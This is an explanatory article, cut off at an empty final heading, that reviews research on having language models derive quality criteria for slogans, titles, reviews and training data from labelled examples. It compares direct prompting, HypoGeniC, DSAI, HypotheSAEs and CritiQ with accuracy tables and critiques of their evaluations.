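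The hotel reviews contain far more information about who wrote them than GPT-4o put into its criteria. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify reviews from the same collection. It reached 84% accuracy after training on 200 reviews and 91% after 1,000, while GPT-4o's best criteria reached about 69%. However, thirty reviews contain less information than 200, and part of what RoBERTa learned may be small habits of word choice that are hard to state as a criterion.

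### What the model still saw without examples

Only direct prompting compares a model that has seen labelled data with one that hasn't. In the "without" version of the other two methods, GPT-4o saw no examples, but it did see how accurate its criteria were, which the researchers calculated using labels. A criterion that survives because it did well on validation data is grounded, since different labels could have eliminated it.

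This information helped more than the examples did. Without examples, refinement raised the average accuracy of the five criteria from 62.12% with direct prompting to 66.76%, a gain of 4.6 points. Adding examples to the direct prompt raised accuracy by 0.6 points. Liu, Yu and He accept that data helps to select criteria, though in their experiments it did not help GPT-4o write them. This suggests that the company with several hundred slogans could ask a model for many criteria without showing it any slogans, then use the slogans to test which criteria work.

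The tasks were also familiar. Personal attacks are an obvious sign of an unhealthy online comment, and GPT-4o listed them with and without examples. In the lists the researchers print, the criterion that genuine hotel reviews mention good and bad sides of the stay is worded almost identically in both versions. These reviews have been public since 2011 and are widely studied, so GPT-4o may have been trained on published findings about them. Liu, Yu and He limit their main conclusion to tasks for which models have had a lot of relevant training data.

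### Ratings of novelty and quality

A model rated the novelty of each of GPT-4o's criteria from 1 to 5. The average was 2.67 without examples and 2.45 with them, and most of the difference came from HypoGeniC (2.84 and 2.36). If the examples had given GPT-4o ideas that it could not have recalled from training, the criteria should have looked more novel with them. Ratings of helpfulness were almost equal, at 4.01 without examples and 3.95 with them.

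Examples can also narrow what a model proposes. The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model saw pairs of biomedical observations and hypotheses before writing its own hypotheses. Adding more pairs to the prompt made the model's hypotheses less novel and more often correct.

For the three text tasks, nine people also compared pairs of criteria, one written with examples and one without. In each task, they chose the criterion written without examples more often, though the overall preference was slight. Their votes are weak evidence of which criteria work. Zhou and colleagues note that people do about as well as chance at telling these genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, so a person is unlikely to know which criterion would do better. People may prefer the criterion that sounds familiar.

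### Reversed, random and one-sided labels

Liu, Yu and He then reversed the labels in the direct prompt, assigned them at random, or showed examples of only one class. In most cases, accuracy stayed within 3 points of the result without examples. The main exception was hotel reviews with reversed labels, where accuracy fell by about 4.5 points.

Reversing the labels lowered the average accuracy of the five criteria only from 62.7% to 60.0%. If GPT-4o had fully followed the reversed labels, it would have described the wrong class, and accuracy would have fallen to about 37%. The actual drop was about a tenth of that. It was smaller still, from 62.8% to 61.9%, when the researchers attached a label to each example instead of sorting the examples into two groups. As with slogans and paper titles, GPT-4o mostly relied on its prior knowledge. But the test prompt named the task, so GPT-4o could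 also have ignored an absurd criterion when it classified the new items, which would hide part of the effect.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the criteria change. With all five criteria in use, reversing the labels changed nearly half of the predictions for hotel reviews, but few in the other four tasks. New mistakes and new correct answers partly cancel out in the overall accuracy.

A smaller experiment shows more directly how GPT-4o handles mislabelled examples. The researchers gave it six texts labelled as positive in sentiment, of which zero to five were actually negative. They asked it to write a criterion for positive sentiment and list the examples that supported the criterion, and repeated this with 50 random seeds. Even when five of the six texts were negative, GPT-4o avoided citing them and cited about one example on average, which matches the one text that was actually positive.

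Liu, Yu and He conclude that the model relied on prior knowledge and ignored the pattern in the examples. But it must have used the content of the texts to find the one that was really positive. It treated the other five as mislabeled, which is reasonable, because "positive sentiment" has a fixed meaning that a few wrong labels don't change. "Good slogan" has no such meaning, and an art director's choices can't be wrong in the same way. Zhou and colleagues excluded sentiment from their own experiments because models can probably classify it correctly without examples.

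### Criteria that the researchers planted

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, compared the same kinds of method on seven real tasks and on artificial tasks with planted criteria. The real tasks again included hotel reviews, along with others such as predicting which of two tweets people would share more. The table gives the accuracy in percent on new items from the same sources as the examples:

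| Model | No examples | Direct prompting with examples | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 61.4 | 62.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.8 | 72.6 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.4 | 67.1 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 61.6 | 61.2 | 66.7 |

Examples in a direct prompt made almost no difference for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, as in the five tasks above, but they added almost 11 points for Qwen. The earlier finding does not hold for all models, even on real tasks. For every model, HypoGeniC scored 5 to 11 points higher than the lists written without examples. However, it uses labels both to write criteria and to select them, and the experiment does not test these uses separately.

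Planted criteria give a more direct test. In one artificial task, the model reads short political texts and predicts how the writer will vote. The texts contain phrases such as "champions gun rights", and a formula with random weights determines which phrases go with which vote. A supporter of gun rights may therefore vote Democratic, so knowledge of American politics helps little. Without examples, no model recovered more than 20% of the planted criteria in this task or in a similar one about personality. With HypoGeniC, the best models recovered 66.7% and 48.3% on the easiest versions of the two tasks. This is the strongest evidence that a model can learn criteria from data and write them down.

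Some planted criteria are easier to guess, though. In another task, students with good grades were admitted to college, and in the easiest version all four models recovered more than half of the criteria without seeing any example students.

The recovery rate is roughly the product of two scores. One is the share of planted features, such as the mathematics grade, that the list mentions at all. The other measures whether the list describes the effect of the feature correctly, so "students with an F are admitted" scores zero if the planted criterion requires an A. These are the averages over all artificial tasks and difficulty levels, in percent:

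| Model | No examples | Direct prompting with examples | Iterative refinement | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 21 | 30 | 18 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24 | 31 | 19 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18 | 30 | 21 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 14 | 29 | 19 | 44 |

HypoGeniC kept up to 20 criteria, while the direct prompt asked for five at a time, so the longer list may explain part of HypoGeniC's lead. HypoGeniC also led in accuracy on new items, which a longer list does not raise so easily. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 37% without examples, 43% with direct prompting and 50% with HypoGeniC.

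The separate scores also show that comparing lists of criteria can overstate a model's prior knowledge. Without examples, GPT-4o mini named 71% of the planted features but scored only 27% for describing their effects. With HypoGeniC, it scored 95% and 48%. A judge who matches criteria by topic would give the list written without examples a high recall, although most of its descriptions of the effects are wrong.

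### Difficulty, noise and reversed criteria

At the easiest level of the artificial tasks, with one planted feature and no errors, HypoGeniC recovered 75.0% of the criteria with GPT-4o mini and 93.8% with DeepSeek. The rates fell quickly as Liu, Huang and colleagues made the data more realistic. When they falsified up to 30% of the outcomes, the rates dropped to 36.2% and 40.0%. Irrelevant features lowered them similarly, to 41.7% and 38.3%. Criteria that combined two features were no harder to find, but with the most complex combinations the best model recovered only 38.8%. Human quality judgments are noisy and depend on many features, so they probably resemble the harder data more than the easy data.

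In the college admission task, the researchers also reversed the criteria, so that students with an F in mathematics got in. With few features or simple combinations, every model except GPT-4o mini still recovered the criteria. With more complex data, all four models had average rates below 15%.

This seems to contradict the finding that reversed labels hardly affect GPT-4o's criteria. One likely reason for the difference is that the simple admission data provide stronger evidence. Every admitted student in them contradicts the model's prior, and a single grade explains every admission decision. In the hotel reviews, even the best correct criterion is right only 69% of the time, so many of the 30 examples would fit the model's prior whether or not the labels were reversed. HypoGeniC also gives the model feedback on its mistakes, whereas the direct prompt used for the reversed labels in the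 five tasks does not.

Yang, Wu and Yue (2026), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, varied the data further in two artificial tasks. In Shoes, the model has to work out which shoes count as suitable for business, for example black, expensive, formal leather shoes. In Zendo, named after a game of guessing rules, it reads descriptions of coloured pieces and has to find a rule about how they are arranged. They measured accuracy on new items and not whether the model had stated the planted criteria. With 100 items, two planted rules and 10% wrong labels, GPT-4o scored as follows:

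| Method | Shoes | Zendo |
|---|---|---|
| HypoGeniC | 51.7% | 73.3% |
| Iterative refinement, with criteria written as code | 96.7% | 50.0% |
| Model and logic solver combined | 87.9% | 76.7% |

In the last method, GPT-4o chooses the vocabulary, such as "leather" or "touches", and translates each description into it. A separate program then searches for the rules that best fit all the items.

Each test used about 20 new items in each of three runs, so differences of a few points are not meaningful, but the difference on Shoes is far larger. With HypoGeniC, GPT-4o did no better than guessing, although its idea of a business shoe must agree with at least one of the planted rules. With code, it sorted the shoes almost perfectly. The code version also received its data as structured lists instead of sentences, so the methods differ in more than one way. Still, the same model can appear to learn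 nothing or nearly everything from its examples, depending on the procedure.

Wrong labels barely affected HypoGeniC in these tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the method's reliance on what the model can already do, which would make it less dependent on the labels.

The effect of more examples is also uneven. Zhou and colleagues planted one simple rule in a task, that customers buy shoes the same colour as their shirt. All three models found the rule, and accuracy rose steadily from 10 examples to 200. But on the real tasks, accuracy sometimes peaked at 25 or 100 examples.

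Newer methods let the model test its ideas by running code on the whole dataset. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) presents one called ExperiGen, which had the highest accuracy in 9 of 10 comparisons with HypoGeniC and other methods. In discussions where people try to change each other's minds, ExperiGen found that being among the first to reply doubled the chance of success. The program had to rank the replies within each discussion to detect this, because the pattern isn't visible in any single comment.

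### Newer models and examples that contradict them

Earlier research on reversed labels gave models labelled examples and asked them to classify a new one. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that small models mostly ignored the reversal, and that training models to follow instructions made them rely more on the labels' usual meaning.

Later results for small models conflict. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that models gave the reversed label for film reviews about half the time, as they would by guessing. It also reports that no answer matched both the true and the reversed label, which would be impossible with two opposite labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model, including those with little more than a billion parameters, learned reversed labels in one group of tasks. The number of examples may explain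 some of the disagreement. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a model that learned reversed labels for financial news but needed many more examples to do so than to adopt a persona.

Larger and newer models seem better at this, at least with images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 235 billion parameters on images that conflict with what the models learned in training. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32. In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), four commercial models learned arbitrary names for four kinds of image. After eight examples, their accuracies were between 50% and 89%, compared with 25% for guessing. But when the images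 had their ordinary names, a handful of correct examples lowered the accuracy of one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 88% to 12%, so success with an arbitrary rule doesn't guarantee that examples help in general.

Arbitrary label names are an easier test than reversed ones, because they have no meaning that competes with the examples. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the influence of the examples and the influence of the labels' meaning inside three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. When the labels were ordinary words, the two influences ran through separate components. If larger models work the same way, both influences can be present in one answer, and their balance can differ from task to task.

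These experiments measure a model's labels, whereas criterion extraction requires the model to state the rule. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models that stated the hidden rules more accurately also tended to play more efficiently, but the correlation was only 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. Some models may have played well by recalling similar situations instead of working out the rules. A model could sort slogans exactly as an art director does and still give textbook criteria when asked for its reasons.

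## A pipeline that counts traits instead of asking for a list

A model may describe a single text accurately even if it falls back on textbook criteria when asked for a list. Cho and colleagues based their remedy, a pipeline called DSAI (short for Data Scientist AI), on this idea. The model describes one slogan at a time, without being asked what makes a slogan good, and a program counts the descriptions to find which are more common among the good slogans.

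### The five steps

The pipeline starts with perspectives, which are questions one can ask about any text, such as which place it targets or whether it looks to the future. The model reads a sample of good and bad texts and proposes perspectives, each with instructions for answering and an example. The prompt does not label the texts or mention quality. The researchers asked the model for 50 perspectives three times and removed duplicates.

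In the second step, the model answers these questions in a word or two for every text. For the slogan "Adamis Pharmaceuticals - Finding a way to put patients first", it answered "declarative" for syntax and "promotion" for purpose.

The answers vary in wording, so in the third step the model sorts them into groups. For syntax, it sorted about 80 different answers into nine groups, such as "declarative" and "interrogative", but mistakenly put "descriptive phrase" in two of them. Each group is a trait that a text either has or lacks.

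In the fourth step, a program calculates what share of the texts with each trait are good. The model then writes a criterion that recommends the trait if the share is above half, or advises against it if the share is below half (for example, "Avoid sentences with low clarity").

The last step ranks the criteria by prominence:

$$\text{prominence} = |2 \times P(\text{good} \mid \text{trait}) - 1|$$

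For example, the model found an optimistic tone with a focus on quality in 14 slogans, 13 of which were good. The share of good slogans is 13/14, or 0.929, so the trait's prominence is 2 × 0.929 − 1 = 0.857. Prominence is 0 if half of the texts with the trait are good, and 1 if all are good or all are bad. The user chooses a threshold and keeps the criteria above it.

Prominence, like discriminative power, can be misleading if the good and bad sets differ in size. The two sets here are the same size, but a company with more good slogans than bad ones would first have to sample the same number from each.

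### What happens when the labels change

The labels affect the result through the count. Swapping them would make 1 of the 14 slogans good instead of 13 and change the value inside the absolute value bars from +0.857 to −0.857. The prominence would stay the same, but the criterion would become to avoid optimistic talk of quality. This would happen whatever the model has learned about slogans, because it describes them all without access to the labels. But when the labels were swapped in the direct prompts, most of GPT-4o's criteria stayed the same.

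Cho and colleagues did not publish a run of DSAI with reversed labels. Such a run would mainly test the fourth step, where the prompt tells the model whether a trait is desirable. A model told to recommend low clarity might soften the criterion or reverse it. There is some evidence that it would follow the label, since it has produced criteria that depart from standard writing advice. For news headlines that many people clicked on, it wrote that a sentence "should convey information of lesser importance effectively".

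### Where prior knowledge still comes in

The program can count only the traits that the model's perspectives cover. Two of the twelve expert criteria for titles matched nothing on DSAI's list, however low the threshold. One of them, putting important terms first, applied to 100% of the good titles and 11% of the bad ones, so its prominence would have been about 0.80. The labels strongly supported this criterion, but apparently no perspective captured it.

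Prior knowledge can also help the model choose the right perspectives. The prompt in the first step does not mention slogans, but anyone who reads "Your Brand Destination For Swimwear" can tell it is advertising. Two of the perspectives printed in the paper, whether a text looks to the future and whether it makes a comparison, are close to expert criteria for slogans. DSAI's recall therefore depends partly on what the model already knew about advertising. Prior knowledge matters less here than with a direct prompt, because a familiar perspective ranks highly only if the labels support it.

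The model's prior knowledge also affects how it judges each text, for instance whether the tone is pleasant. The labels also came from GPT-4o, so the scores are probably higher than they would be with an art director's labels.

### Recall at different thresholds

A higher threshold gives a shorter list and lower recall:

| Texts | Prominence threshold | Criteria on the list | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
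| Slogans | 0.003 | 235 | 100% (9 of 9) |
| Slogans | 0.348 | 83 | 88.9% (8) |
| Slogans | 0.549 | 44 | 77.8% (7) |
| Slogans | 0.714 | 15 | 66.7% (6) |
| Slogans | 0.857 | 5 | 33.3% (3) |
| Titles | 0 | 199 | 83.3% (10 of 12) |
| Titles | 0.692 | 40 | 75.0% (9) |
| Titles | 0.778 | 29 | 66.7% (8) |

The 100% recall for slogans comes from a list of 235 criteria, and under loose matching almost any list that long would do well. Cho and colleagues also write that DSAI still captured all nine criteria at a threshold of 0.348, but their table gives eight. Both can be true if the ninth match has a prominence of exactly 0.348 and drops out at that threshold. In that case, about 84 criteria would be enough for full recall.

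DSAI's lists match about as many expert criteria as lists of similar length from the simpler methods. Its 15 most prominent slogan criteria match six expert criteria, as do the 18 that GPT-4o wrote after seeing only good slogans. Its top 83 match eight, as do the 100 that GPT-4o wrote with no data. For titles, DSAI needs 40 criteria to match nine expert criteria, while the mixed prompt needed only 13. These results give no reason to prefer DSAI for its recall, though they don't show whether its criteria come from the data.

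The long list also contains contradictions. One slogan criterion recommends "specific and detailed information", and another recommends a general level of detail that suits a wide audience. Both have a prominence below 0.02, so even a low threshold removes them.

Criteria with similar wording may not pick out the same texts. When GPT-4o labelled the slogans, it found the brand name in 99% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, or about 774 in total. The closest match among DSAI's most prominent criteria is mentioning a relevant company, and its count is based on 213 slogans. That count doesn't fit GPT-4o's labels, whether the 213 slogans are those that name a company or those that don't. Cho and colleagues had a judgement on every expert criterion for every slogan, so they could have compared the slogans directly instead of matching sentences by hand.

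### Rare and common traits

Prominence does not reflect how many texts have a trait. For example, two slogan criteria both score 0.833. One is an optimistic tone that encourages engagement, which the model found in 108 slogans, 99 of them good. The other is the use of cultural references that fit "consumptive themes", which it found in 12 slogans, 11 of them good.

If a trait has nothing to do with quality, each slogan that has it is equally likely to be good or bad. The chance that at least 11 of 12 fall on the same side is then

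$$2 \times \frac{12 + 1}{2^{12}} \approx 0.006$$

or about 6 in 1,000. That is small for a single trait, but DSAI tests hundreds of traits and puts the highest scores at the top. Among 100 unrelated traits of this rarity, 0.6 would be expected to score at least 0.833. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole top of the ranking, but it could easily explain one or two entries. A 95% confidence interval for prominence runs from about 0.29 to 0.97 for the 12 slogans, and from 0.70 to 0.91 for the 108.

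Many of the high-scoring criteria probably rest on even fewer slogans. DSAI keeps a trait if it occurs in more than six texts. The paper lists the twenty most prominent criteria that occur in at least 11 slogans, and the lowest prominence among them is 0.549. In total, 44 criteria have at least that prominence, so more than half of them probably occur in only 7 to 10 slogans. The same comparison suggests that at least four of the top five criteria are this rare. To score above 0.857 with 7 to 10 slogans, a trait must occur only in good slogans or only in bad ones. A trait that is unrelated to quality and occurs in seven slogans has a 1 in 64 chance of doing so.

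Common traits have the opposite problem. Only 600 slogans are good, so a trait found in 1,185 of the 1,200 must occur in at least 585 bad ones, and its prominence cannot exceed 0.013. Conciseness, which is that common, has a prominence of 0.011 and ranks near the bottom of the list, although judging from these figures, 14 of the 15 slogans without it are bad. A threshold on prominence will always remove a requirement that nearly all slogans meet, even if the requirement is sound.

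Some criteria in DSAI's ranking look like discoveries. One is to avoid the ampersand, which DSAI found in 34 slogans, 27 of them bad. Some slogans in the collection, such as "Commercial Printing, Packaging and Fulfillment Services in Miami", read like web page titles, where ampersands are common, so the advice may suit this collection in particular. Few people would include it in a general checklist for slogans, so it is a good candidate for a grounded criterion.

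DSAI also found patterns in human labels. The researchers applied it to Reddit comments, using highly upvoted comments as the good set. The most prominent criterion was to avoid unnecessary criticism, with a prominence of 0.67. Of the 110 comments that contained criticism, 92 were in the bad set, far more than chance would explain. The prominence is lower than the top scores for slogans, but it is based on much more data.

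### Checks on the same texts

To test the ranking, Cho and colleagues divided the criteria into five groups by prominence and drew ten from each. A model then judged which texts met each criterion, and the researchers calculated its discriminative power, as they had for the lists from direct prompts. The averages were:

| Prominence of the criteria | Slogans | Titles |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 0.66 | 0.68 |
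| Second | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Third | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Highest group | 0.80 | 0.91 |

All the scores were 0.5 or higher. The criteria that GPT-4o wrote after seeing only good texts averaged 0.73 for slogans and 0.62 for titles. Every DSAI group scored higher than these criteria on titles, but only the top two did on slogans. The slogan figures are less reliable because six of the fourth group's nine scores also appear in the highest group, identical to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

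However, the check used the same texts and labels as the ranking. If the model judges every text the same way both times, discriminative power is (1 + prominence) / 2, so a high prominence guarantees a high score. The check tests whether a criterion, once the model has put it into words, still picks out the texts that the program counted. A trait that 11 good slogans share by luck could pass and still not help to sort new slogans. To detect this, the researchers would have to calculate prominence on some of the texts and test the criteria on the rest. They report no such test for slogans or titles.

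They also had the model check its own work, and they report that it confirmed more than 98% of its descriptions of texts, 94% of its groupings and 98% of its worded criteria. The detailed counts for the descriptions show higher error rates than that, with 11 errors in 258 for slogans (about 4%) and 29 in 405 for titles (about 7%). People would probably have found more errors, because a model that misreads "pleasant" once is likely to misread it again when it checks the answer.

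### Cost and a small test on spam

The researchers calculate that describing 100 texts from 10 perspectives costs $2.44. About four fifths of this goes to the second step, in which the model handles one text and three perspectives per call. At the same prices, that step alone would take 60,000 calls and cost about $300 for 1,200 texts and 150 perspectives, while a direct prompt needs only one call.

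The only test of the criteria on a practical task is a "toy" experiment with 20 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones. The five most prominent criteria classified the messages well, and the five least prominent did poorly. This supports the ranking, since useless criteria should rank low. But Cho and colleagues describe no comparison with criteria written without data, and any model's training data includes a good deal about spam. They also don't say whether the 40 messages were among those used to calculate prominence.

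### Other methods that let the data select

In DSAI, a model proposes traits, and the data determine which ones to keep. An earlier paper, *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), uses the same principle. GPT-3 receives samples from two collections of texts and proposes descriptions. The aim is to find one that is true more often in one collection than in the other, so a familiar description is useful only if the texts support it.

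Hiding the task from the model may be unnecessary. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) compares a version of this method with a variant that also tells the model what the user wants to find out. The variant was correct 12% more often on artificial problems and proposed relevant differences 31% more often on real ones. Prior knowledge does less harm when the method can use the data to reject bad proposals, so hiding the task may have caused DSAI to miss some useful perspectives, such as the position of important terms in a title.

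HypotheSAEs, the method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), finds predictive features before describing them in words. It turns each text into an embedding, then trains a sparse autoencoder without using labels. This small neural network has to reconstruct each embedding from only a few active features, which tends to produce features that correspond to recognisable concepts. A regression then selects the features that best predict the labels, and GPT-4o describes each one by comparing texts where the feature is strongly active with texts where it is weakly active. The embeddings come from a trained model, so they also carry prior knowledge, but no model has to propose the right questions in advance.

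Movva and colleagues also calculate how much predictive power a feature can lose when GPT-4o puts it into words. Let $Z$ mean that the feature is active in a text and $\hat{Z}$ that the text fits the description. The separation score $S$ is the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the property, ignoring its sign. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(P(\hat{Z}=0),\, P(Z=0))}$$

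Here precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active. If both are 80% and the property occurs in 10% of texts, the loss is at most 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22. For a feature with a separation score of 0.30, a loose description can therefore lower the guaranteed minimum to 0.08. DSAI has the same weakness in its fourth step, where the criterion may not describe the trait the program counted.

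The separation score is also fairer to common traits than prominence is. Good slogans make up 51% of the concise ones but only 7% of the 15 that aren't concise, so conciseness has a separation score of 0.44, compared with a prominence of 0.011. The separation score is uncertain too, because only 15 slogans lack the trait, but it would at least bring the trait to someone's attention.

Movva and colleagues tested their results on new texts, which is the main advantage over DSAI's evaluation. HypotheSAEs produced 20 hypotheses for each of three collections: pairs of headlines with click rates, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches in Congress with the speaker's party. A hypothesis counted as significant if it still predicted the outcome on held-out texts when tested together with the other 19. The significance threshold was 0.0025 instead of the usual 0.05, to allow for 20 tests.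 Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 passed, compared with 20 for HypoGeniC and at most 24 for the two other methods. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock tended to get more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question tended to get fewer.

They also tested whether the method could recover criteria they had chosen themselves. They labelled a Wikipedia article as positive if it belonged to any of five topics, then checked whether each hypothesis picked out the same articles as one of the topics. The average F1 was 0.58, compared with 0.15 for HypoGeniC. Two hypotheses matched their topics exactly, and the other three were too narrow or too broad. For example, one covered only New York highways when the topic was roads across the Northeast. Topics are probably easier to detect in embeddings than qualities such as a pleasant tone, so the result may not carry over to slogans. Peng, Movva and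 colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones.

A pattern can hold on new texts without reflecting quality. One of DSAI's prominent criteria for titles is to make learning methods the main topic, which was true of 11 titles, 10 of them good. If this isn't luck, papers on learning methods may have clearer titles for some other reason, and an author can't improve a title by changing the subject of the paper. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to let researchers name such background factors, which the selection step then takes into account. A company could use this to compare slogans within the same industry, so that the traits of a successful industry don't end up on its checklist.

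## Quality criteria for training data from thirty expert comparisons

Developers of language models collect far more text than they can use for training, so they need criteria for selecting the better texts. *CritiQ* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) extracted such criteria from 25 pairs of Python files, 30 pairs of mathematical texts and 30 pairs of logical reasoning texts. Experts had chosen the better text in each pair, whereas GPT-4o labelled the slogans in the DSAI experiments. The study also compares criteria that a model invented, criteria from published papers and criteria that a model corrected using the experts' choices. Other researchers use similar methods to derive principles from people's preferences between chatbot answers.

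### Four fixed criteria

The usual alternative is for researchers to write the criteria themselves. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) chose four in *QuRating*: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and how much expertise a reader needs. They looked for criteria that apply to many kinds of text, require an understanding of the content, rarely produce ties and complement each other.

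GPT-3.5-turbo then compared 250,000 pairs of texts on each criterion. Wettig and colleagues used pairs because the model judged them more reliably than single texts. In a small test with ten documents, its pairwise choices had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the researchers' own ranking by writing style, compared with 0.61 when it graded each document separately. A smaller model learned from the comparisons to give every text a score $s$, so that the probability of preferring text B to text A is

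$$p(B \succ A) = \sigma(s_B - s_A)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points raises the chance to 88%.

The researchers scored 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and sampled 30 billion for each criterion, favouring high scores. They trained a new model with 1.3 billion parameters on each sample. Across ten tests, a model trained on a random sample averaged 44.9%. Selecting for educational value raised the average to 46.7%, about as much as training on 50% more random text did. The average was 46.2% for facts and trivia and 46.0% for required expertise, but only 45.0% for writing style, which was almost no better than random sampling.

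### How CritiQ finds criteria

CritiQ uses two models. The worker, Qwen2.5-72B, is a fairly cheap model that compares texts, and the manager, GPT-4o, writes and revises criteria. The starting criteria come from a knowledge base of 342 criteria that GPT-4o mini extracted from research papers introducing datasets. A model first decides which of them apply to the domain. The worker then judges the experts' pairs with each of these, and the program keeps the most accurate, up to 20, that are right more than half the time. If fewer than 20 qualify, the manager writes the rest.

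The program then improves the criteria in three rounds for code and logic and five for mathematics. In each round, the worker judges every expert pair once per criterion. For mathematics and logic, the program keeps a criterion unchanged if its accuracy is at least 80%. If the accuracy is 70% or lower, the program drops the criterion and the manager writes a new one. If the accuracy is between these thresholds, the manager receives each pair that the worker got wrong, with the experts' choice and the worker's reasoning, and rewrites the criterion's description. The program adopts the new version only if it is at least as accurate as the old one. For code, the thresholds are 90% and 80%. The final list consists of the most accurate criteria from all rounds.

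To compare two new texts, the worker judges them once for each criterion and takes the majority result. When one prompt contained all the criteria, the worker's average accuracy on new pairs fell from 87.3% to 83.5%.

### Accuracy when a criterion does not apply

The worker can answer "null" if a criterion doesn't apply to a pair, if the two texts are equally good or if it is unsure. The accuracy of a criterion $c$ leaves these pairs out:

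$$\text{acc}(c) = \frac{\text{pairs where the worker's choice matches the experts'}}{\text{all pairs} - \text{pairs where the worker answers "null"}}$$

This is sensible, because a criterion about efficient algorithms shouldn't lose points on configuration files. However, a new description can raise accuracy just by making the worker abstain more often. Suppose the worker answers on all 25 code pairs and gets 21 right (84%). If a new description makes it abstain on 10 pairs, including 3 of its 4 mistakes, it gets 14 of the remaining 15 right (93%). The criterion now passes the 90% threshold, although the worker's choices on those 15 pairs haven't changed.

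The rewritten criteria that Guo and colleagues print strongly emphasize abstaining. The first description of "algorithm efficiency" is a short paragraph about speed and memory, and the rewritten one lists four situations in which the worker should not answer. All three rewritten examples exclude files that contain only import statements. Under the experts' guidelines, such files are low quality, so other criteria have to identify them.

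The worker abstained on more than 60% of pairs for a few of the final code criteria, so the accuracy of those criteria is based on at most nine pairs. Some may have passed by luck, as with DSAI's rarest traits. The majority vote limits their effect, since each criterion has only one of about 20 votes.

### Agreement with experts on new pairs

Guo and colleagues tested the criteria on new pairs that experts had also judged. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the method and the experts chose the same text, averaged over five runs:

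| Criteria | Code | Mathematics | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.02 | 72.86 | 72.99 | 75.96 |
| Invented by GPT-4o | 83.03 | 76.29 | 68.36 | 75.89 |
| From the knowledge base, without further rounds | 86.40 | 78.00 | 85.97 | 83.46 |
| Invented, then improved in rounds | 87.19 | 82.57 | 81.64 | 83.80 |
| From the knowledge base, then improved in rounds | 89.33 | 84.57 | 88.06 | 87.32 |
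| Small scorer trained on the worker's votes | 89.89 | 90.00 | 90.22 | 90.04 |

The invented criteria are a baseline made without data. For code, the researchers asked GPT-4o for 20 criteria that people use to compare Python files. On average, the worker agreed with the experts no more often with these criteria than without any. Its prior knowledge was already enough to agree with them on about three quarters of the pairs, and the criteria only listed similar knowledge.

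The average includes a gain of 3 points in mathematics and a loss of 5 in logic. The loss may come from the experts' unusual definition of quality in logic. Their guidelines favour texts that make the reader reason from one step to the next, but GPT-4o was only asked how to tell which of two texts is "more logical", which could lead it to criteria about consistency instead. If so, the experts' standard is hardest to guess in logic, which is also where the full method improved most on the invented criteria, by almost 20 points.

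Familiar criteria can make the worker less accurate. The researchers also tried TextGrad, in which a model revises a whole prompt in response to criticism of the answers. Its prompt for code emphasised readability, efficiency, coding conventions and maintainability, and accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.7%. The experts' guidelines also mention readability and maintainability, but they put more weight on whether a file teaches programming and makes sense on its own.

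### Invented, published and corrected criteria

Using the knowledge base raised average accuracy by 7.6 points over the invented criteria, and improving the invented criteria in rounds raised it by 7.9. Doing both raised it by 11.4, so the two gains partly overlap.

The knowledge-base result without further rounds still depends on the experts' pairs, because the program used them to choose the 20 criteria. The published criteria may be better than those GPT-4o invents, or any large pool of criteria might work as well if the experts' choices determine which ones to keep. To separate these explanations, one test could use 20 relevant criteria drawn at random from the knowledge base, and another could use the experts' pairs to select 20 from 342 criteria invented by GPT-4o.

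In this table, every method that did clearly better than the worker alone used the experts' pairs. This fits Liu, Yu and He's finding that labels help more with selecting criteria than with writing them. But improvement in rounds combines selection with rewriting, so the table doesn't show how much the rewriting helped.

Rewriting can also change a published criterion completely. The criterion "error analysis" from the knowledge base originally required a thorough analysis of flaws in reasoning. The version for code keeps the name but is about handling exceptions, checking inputs and logging errors.

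The final criteria are at least partly grounded in the experts' choices, because the program used those choices to select and rewrite the criteria. Guo and colleagues don't report a run with the choices reversed, which would test how much the criteria depend on them.

In the table, the full method beats each of the two partial versions by only about 13 or 14 pairs out of roughly 380. It beats the invented criteria by about 43 pairs, more than half of them in logic. The evidence that the experts' pairs help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the knowledge base and the rounds work better together than separately.

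### Comparison with the fixed criteria

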